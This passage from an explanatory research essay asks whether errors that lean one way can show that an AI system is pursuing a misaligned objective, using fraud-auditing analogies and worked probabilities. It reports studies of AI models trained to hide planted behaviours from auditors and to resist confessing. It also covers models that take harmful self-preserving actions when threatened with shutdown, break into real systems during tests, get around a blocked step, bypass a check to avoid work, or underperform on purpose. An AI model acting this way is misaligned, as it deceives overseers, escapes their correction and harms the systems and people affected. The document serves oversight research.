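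*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) summarises CrowdStrike's tests but doesn't repeat them, so it adds no independent evidence. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model, but that model had been trained on R1's answers, and the same team tested it. Because R1 is public, other researchers can run the experiment with their own tasks and a grader that isn't shown the political details.

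### Searching for a planted behaviour

Outsiders can't check an explanation of R1's behaviour against a full record of its training. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers would not want (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. It also cites a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify models that deliberately performed badly.

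Once a human team knows what was planted in a model, it can't investigate that model afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers trained half of the models on sample conversations and half on invented documents that described the behaviour. They also trained all of them not to confess to it.

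The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue many pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
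| Conversation, plus supplying the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The direction of the answers was enough to reveal some biases. The investigator needed only conversation to reliably identify flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these behaviours appeared in ordinary replies.

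Biases that appeared only under certain conditions were harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, but did better with a tool that made the model write users' messages. Some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, probably because similar users had appeared in the training material. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the tool, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. The direction of the model's feedback confirmed the bias, but the investigator first needed a trace of the training data to know which users to compare.

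Internal inspection sometimes provided a similar clue. Another model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In tests on one version of this model, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs through conversation alone. It succeeded in eight when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool picked out topics such as AI governance, so the investigator asked about them. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. But supplying the first words of the model's replies, which requires no access to its internal activity, worked in 15 runs.

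Overall, internal tools were less useful than the best prompting methods. On the models that were easiest to investigate, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Attempts to make models more honest did the most damage, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

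Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue pieces of text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers warn that even these models may be easier to investigate than one that developed a bias gradually during ordinary training, because narrow training leaves clearer traces.

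All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in an ordinary model. They also don't show whether it could distinguish a goal from a bias learned in training, because the researchers scored each guess only against a description of the behaviour.

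## Can direction distinguish a misaligned objective from a bug?

Suppose an AI agent maintains software that scores AI models on a set of tasks, including the model the agent runs on. The agent's developers find 20 faults in the software, such as accepting answers after the time limit and leaving failed runs out of an average. Sixteen of the faults raise the score of the agent's own model relative to its rivals, and four lower it. An auditor who saw such a pattern in a company's estimates would wonder whether the managers had skewed them. Should the developers suspect the agent of pursuing higher scores for itself?

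The argument that they should has five premises:

1. Bugs have no beneficiary, so the errors they cause balance out.
2. A misaligned objective pushes errors towards the outcome it favours.
3. An investigator can name the beneficiary before she looks at the errors.
4. The errors are independent of each other.
5. Nothing else produces the same lean.

### Earlier comparisons with fraud

Nobody seems to have published this argument or proposed using the direction of errors to test for a misaligned objective. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison with auditing. It starts from the fraud triangle, a theory that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, see an opportunity and can rationalise the act. For AI agents, it replaces pressure with a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and rationalisation with the reasoning an agent writes before it acts.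 But it tests for harmful actions, not for whether ordinary mistakes tend to fall in one direction.

In *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) add a fourth condition to the fraud triangle, which is that outsiders can't see how an AI system reaches its decisions. They argue that this makes it hard to tell an unintentional fault from deliberate manipulation. They mostly have in mind manipulation by people who build or use AI systems.

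An article from the Swiss business school IMD comes closer to the argument about direction. It points out that a company can dismiss any one pattern in its AI system's output as a bug, but several patterns start to look like evidence when compared with the company's public promises. That evidence is about what the company rewards, though, not about a goal of the system's own.

Other researchers have considered the question without comparing it to auditing. Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent caught putting a bug in the code that monitors it. This looks like sabotage, but the agent may only have been confused. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating which explanation is right.

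### Whether bugs balance

Bugs have no purpose, but their errors can still tend in one direction. Truncation always lowered the Vancouver index, and the Horizon bug at Dalmellington could only create shortfalls.

Language models' errors can also lean in one direction. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) compares the questions that Qwen3-32B could usually solve with the questions it chose to answer. In 20% of cases it answered a question it usually got wrong, and in 3.4% it refused one it usually got right, so about 85% of these misjudgments were overconfident. The figures don't show that the model was trying to look capable, although an analyst could easily name a beneficiary, since a model that always has an answer looks more capable.

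The developers can answer this objection by measuring the balance instead of assuming it. They could collect faults from similar software written by people, or by agents whose own models weren't being scored, and count how many happen to favour a particular model. They would have to search both collections in the same way, since a one-sided search can make faults appear to favour one side.

### What an objective would do to the errors

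A system with a misaligned objective might act on it rarely, so that most of its errors are ordinary ones. If a tenth of the agent's faults serve its objective and the rest split evenly, 55% of all its faults will favour its own model. Among 20 faults, that is 11 instead of 10, a difference nobody would notice. Among 400 independent faults, the developers would expect 220 in the agent's favour instead of 200, an excess of 20 when random variation would typically be about 10. But few programs have 400 known faults with separate causes.

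*If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will choose to act where it has a plausible innocent explanation. Similarly, a manager may find it easier to hide a misstatement in an industry where honest errors are common.

But even if an agent that wants a higher score scatters small faults in both directions, their total effect must still raise the score. The developers should therefore add up the faults' effects on the score as well as counting their directions. For example, 19 faults might each lower the score by 0.1 points while one raises it by 5. Most of the faults then lower the score, but their total effect is +3.1 points. However, the whole gain comes from one fault, and an ordinary bug could have been just as large.

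### Naming the beneficiary first

An auditor can read the finance director's contract and see that her bonus depends on profit, but the developers have no such document for the agent. They might guess that the agent would aim for high scores so that people keep using it, or for low scores if high ones lead to tighter restrictions. Like the auditor, they should write down their guess before they check which way the errors go.

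Some beneficiaries would be hard to guess. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other AI models, and few investigators would have listed another company's model as a possible beneficiary. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

Correctly identifying who benefits from an error can also lead to the wrong explanation. In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.5 search results containing false and damaging claims about Anthropic, and the model made up different results. Anthropic was the obvious beneficiary, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that, on closer examination, the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection, an attempt to take control of it through text planted in its sources. The model had been trained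 to ignore such text.

The developers can still make a reasonable list of possible beneficiaries. Zhang and colleagues use five intermediate goals that, in theory, would help a capable agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping its current goals, reasoning better, having better tools and gaining resources. Testing all five makes a false alarm more likely than testing only one. If balanced faults would produce a suspicious lean towards any given one 0.6% of the time, and the five tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3%.

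Alternatively, the developers could use ten of the 20 faults to guess the beneficiary and the other ten to test the guess. Eight or more of the second ten would favour the guessed beneficiary by chance about 5% of the time, so this safeguard leaves the developers with much less evidence.

### Twenty faults or one

In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to ignore or misread evidence that the internet was real. These mistakes were in the same direction, because each one gave the model a reason to continue its task.

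The four incidents involved seven test runs, but these provide far fewer than seven independent signs of bias. One outside company built all the tests. Four of the runs were repeats of the same test, and the model attacked the same target in all four. Every set of instructions also falsely stated that there was no internet access, which would make even an unbiased reader more likely to conclude that the internet was simulated.

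A standard formula shows how much such connections matter. If every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, then *n* errors carry about as much information about the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 20 errors and a correlation of only 0.2, the result is about four. If one defect causes all 20 errors, *r* is 1 and the count is one.

Software developers can often group errors by cause, which is harder for auditors. A developer can fix one defect, rerun every failed case and see which errors disappear. If 12 disappear, they count as one error. But separate defects can still share a source. An agent that misunderstood the scoring rules might write five different faulty functions, all wrong in the same direction.

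A misaligned objective would itself be a shared cause of the errors, so finding that they share a cause doesn't rule out misalignment. The sign test requires only that the errors would be independent if they were ordinary bugs, so the developers have to check whether an ordinary cause, such as a misunderstood rule, connects them.

Collections of incidents from many users have the same problem. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations that people had posted on the social network X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They merged repeated reports of the same incident, but two separate incidents may still come from one quirk of one model. They also searched for words associated with scheming, and users are more likely to post a conversation that looks sinister. The collection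 can show that such behaviour happens, but the share of errors in it that favour the AI system would be a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

### Sixteen faults out of twenty

Suppose the developers have dealt with these objections. They named the agent's own model as the beneficiary in advance, the 20 faults have separate causes, and ordinary faults in this kind of software are equally likely to help or harm any model. The probability that 16 or more would favour the agent's model is

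(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006.

The five numbers in brackets count the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 faults in its favour.

This doesn't mean the probability of balanced faults is 0.6%. To calculate that probability, the developers need to say how probable each explanation was beforehand and how well it predicts the result. Suppose they start with 90% for balanced faults, 9% for a trained-in lean and 1% for a misaligned objective. Suppose also that under either of the last two, each fault has an 80% chance of favouring the agent's model.

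| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of exactly 16 out of 20 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced faults | 90% | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 16% |
| Trained-in lean | 9% | 0.218 | 0.0196 | 76% |
| Misaligned objective | 1% | 0.218 | 0.0022 | 8% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three. The developers' count is about 47 times as probable under either kind of lean as under balanced faults, so the probability of balanced faults falls from 90% to 16%. The probability of a misaligned objective rises from 1% to 8%, which might justify an expensive investigation. But a trained-in lean is still nine times as probable as a misaligned objective, just as it was before the developers counted the faults. Even if they found thousands more faults with the same lean, the probability of a misaligned objective could not exceed 10%.

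The starting figures are invented, and no reliable count exists to replace them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour with more benign explanations, which is a reason to start with a low figure for misalignment. But those cases were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can be benign, so they don't show how often it is.

The next table keeps the same starting figures and relaxes the other assumptions.

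| What the developers found | Balanced or ordinary faults | Trained-in lean | Misaligned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 independent faults favour the agent | 16.0% | 75.6% | 8.4% |
| The same, but 60% of ordinary faults would favour it anyway | 59.1% | 36.8% | 4.1% |
| Five independent defects, four of which favour it | 77.4% | 20.3% | 2.3% |
| One defect, which favours it | 84.9% | 13.6% | 1.5% |

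When a single defect has caused all the mistakes, the developers have learned almost nothing. The odds of a bias learned in training versus an objective are nine to one in every row.

Those odds would change if the two causes produced leans of different strengths. Suppose an objective makes 95% of faults favour the agent's model, and a trained-in lean makes 80% do so. If all 20 faults favoured the model, that result would be about 31 times as probable under an objective as under a trained-in lean. If only 16 did, the result would be about 16 times as probable under a trained-in lean. But nobody knows these rates, and an agent trying to avoid notice might produce a weaker lean than one acting out of habit. The claim that nothing else produces the same lean therefore fails, regardless of how many faults are counted.

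### Tests that separate the explanations

To change the odds, the developers need tests in which the explanations predict different results.

| Test | Ordinary bug | Trained-in lean | Misaligned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the beneficiary, so that a rival model gains from the same errors | The errors stay the same and now help the rival | The errors follow whatever feature the training rewarded, such as a name or a style | The errors change so that the agent's own model gains again |
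| Change the stakes, so that the scores decide more or nothing | No change | Little change, unless the training linked the lean to such stakes | The lean grows when the agent has more to gain |
| Repair the defect | The gain disappears | The gain disappears, or similar faults recur in similar code | The gain returns by a different route |
| Trace the mechanism | A faulty instruction that ignores who gains | A habit that the developers can connect to the training | A process that selects actions because of the outcome |

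Zhang and colleagues tested ten models in 35 office scenarios. An agent might learn from an email that the company plans to shut it down, and also find an opportunity to prevent this by harmful means. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. They collected 25 responses to each version of each scenario. The table shows how often five of the models chose a harmful action.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
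|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Adding a threat to an opportunity nearly doubled the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as we would expect if the model had a goal of protecting itself. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 nano, so self-protection is a poor explanation for what that model did. The language model that graded the responses also tended to err in one direction, often mistaking neutral phrases for malicious ones. This matters less when comparing conditions, because the same grader marked them all.

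Even Gemini's response to the threat doesn't show that it has a misaligned objective. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. A model that has learned to play along with stories would also misbehave more when the story contains a threat.

The same post describes a stakes test with a different beneficiary. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library. The library was already full of errors that the check would reject, so the model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding work. When the researchers asked what someone else should do in the same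 position, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it hadn't misunderstood the task.

They then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see and expected it to show less after taking a shortcut, but it didn't. They concluded that the model had a real disposition to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly going against the user. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing. The case is hard to place in the table because the disposition responds to stakes, as a goal would, but may be only a habit from training.

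A repair can help tell a bug from a misaligned objective when the system has a chance to get around it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* expects that if a company blocks destructive commands until a user approves them, a confused model will stop causing harm and a subversive one will find another way to cause it. Clearer instructions can also serve as a repair, as in the shutdown experiment mentioned earlier. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in that experiment to an attempt to finish what it took to be its main task.

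A gain that returns by another route is evidence of a goal, but perhaps not of a misaligned one. In the most serious incident Anthropic examined, its model Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload malicious software to a public software library. Registering the address required a phone number, so the model tried to find money for one. When that failed, it found a free email service that the library hadn't blocked. The model was clearly pursuing something, but Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the exercise it had set. Anthropic attributed the harm to recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of that exercise.

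The developers also have to avoid training the system further during a repair test. If they fix one fault in a grader and then resume training, the system may be rewarded for exploiting another fault. The gain would then return by a new route that the system had learned from the further training, even if it had no goal of its own.

Tracing the mechanism would be the most direct test, but current methods seldom settle the question. Two models can take the same action for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model with secret instructions to send $500 to an account whose address differs from a friend's by one letter. The researchers made an innocent version send money to the same account by putting the misspelled address everywhere in its instructions. An investigator who saw only the payments couldn't tell the two models apart, but correcting the spelling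 should separate them, since the innocent model would then pay the friend.

*Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's written reasoning for possible explanations of its behavior, then testing them by changing the model's environment. Nobody knows for certain why a model acted, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

The earlier calculation shows why several tests are necessary. Suppose the gain returns after a repair 60% of the time if the agent has a misaligned objective, 10% if it has a trained-in lean and 2% if its faults are ordinary. If the gain does return, the probability of a misaligned objective rises from 8% to 39%. A second result of the same strength would raise it to about 80%, but only if the two tests don't share a weakness. For example, if the agent had recognised both as tests and was playing along, the second would add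 little.

### What auditors know and what developers can repeat

Auditors usually know who prepared the accounts and what those people stood to gain. They can also ask questions, but the PCAOB requires them to find other evidence for managers' explanations of significant unusual transactions.

Developers can question a model, but they are less able than auditors to judge how far to trust the answers. Training can teach a model not to confess, as it did in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic asked whether it might have caused real harm, and it was more willing to admit the possibility when told that no outside observer would see its reply. A finance director might also give inconsistent answers and admit more in private, but an auditor would understand why.

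Anthropic also relied too much on its models' own explanations at first. In July 2026 it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic's evidence was that Claude had repeatedly said so in its reasoning. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that evidence.

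Developers, unlike auditors, can run the same decision again with something changed. An auditor can't return the finance director to last December, remove her bonus and see whether she estimates the unpaid bills differently. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos 5. It showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the task that had led up to them. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the misreadings.

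Anthropic also restarted the incident from various points after editing what the model could see. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. So its stated belief in a simulation probably wasn't the main reason for its actions. Even with these experiments and access to its training records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

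To rerun a case, investigators need the full history of the model's messages, a copy of the files it was using, and access to the model itself. They may not be able to recreate its contact with outside services. Zweers and colleagues note that outside auditors can usually only supply inputs and observe the outputs. With that access, auditors can swap the beneficiary or change the stakes, but they can't trace the mechanism behind a mistake.

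### When only loans or prices are visible

Many people affected by an AI system can't even choose its inputs. Suppose a bank lets an AI system set its mortgage rates, and the average rate rises from 6.0% to 6.4% over the next year. The change favours the bank, but the system may not have raised the rate for anyone. If safe borrowers pay 5.5% and risky ones pay 7.5%, the average rises by exactly this much when the share of risky borrowers goes from 25% to 45%. An outsider would need details of individual loans to rule this out, and she still wouldn't have the correct rate for each borrower to compare them with.

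The number of loans can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a single defect in a pricing model can overcharge 50,000 borrowers. Comparing banks would help. If 12 banks adopted separately built systems, and each system was equally likely to raise or lower rates relative to similar banks, rates would rise at ten or more of the 12 about 2% of the time. Systems from the same supplier would again count as fewer independent cases.

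A lean towards the bank is also weak evidence of misalignment because the bank presumably wants to make money. If it told the system to maximise profit, higher rates may be what it asked for. Evidence of a misaligned objective would have to come from results the bank didn't want, such as more loans at the expense of profit.

Financial markets raise the same problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes simulations in which trading systems learned to place orders and quickly cancel them because this moved prices in their favour. Traders who do this with intent to deceive commit a crime called spoofing, but nobody had told these systems to deceive. Someone who saw only the prices could tell that they had moved in the trader's favour, but not why. A regulator with the order records could see that the cancelled orders had moved them, but would still have to decide whether "intent" describes a strategy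 that a system learned because it worked.

Outsiders can sometimes find a substitute for an experiment. Researchers used a change in reporting deadlines to test for option backdating, and an economist could compare loan rates just before and after a bank updates its AI system. Testers could also submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, which gives them some control over the inputs. Outsiders should be wary of samples that the company selects. Zweers and colleagues cite research on how an organisation could choose which records to show an auditor to hide discrimination.

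Why a system's results lean one way matters less when legality depends only on outcomes. Zweers and colleagues also cite a study that found mortgage algorithms charged Black and Hispanic applicants higher interest than White applicants. A system could do this because it learned from past biased decisions, or because it was optimizing for profit and identified borrowers who were less likely to shop around. In November 2025, France's equality regulator ruled that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements indirectly discriminated by gender. According to IMD, the regulator examined who saw which advertisements and did not debate intent. A company in that position still has to find the cause before it can correct the system, but unlike people who see only the outcomes, it can rerun the system with altered inputs.
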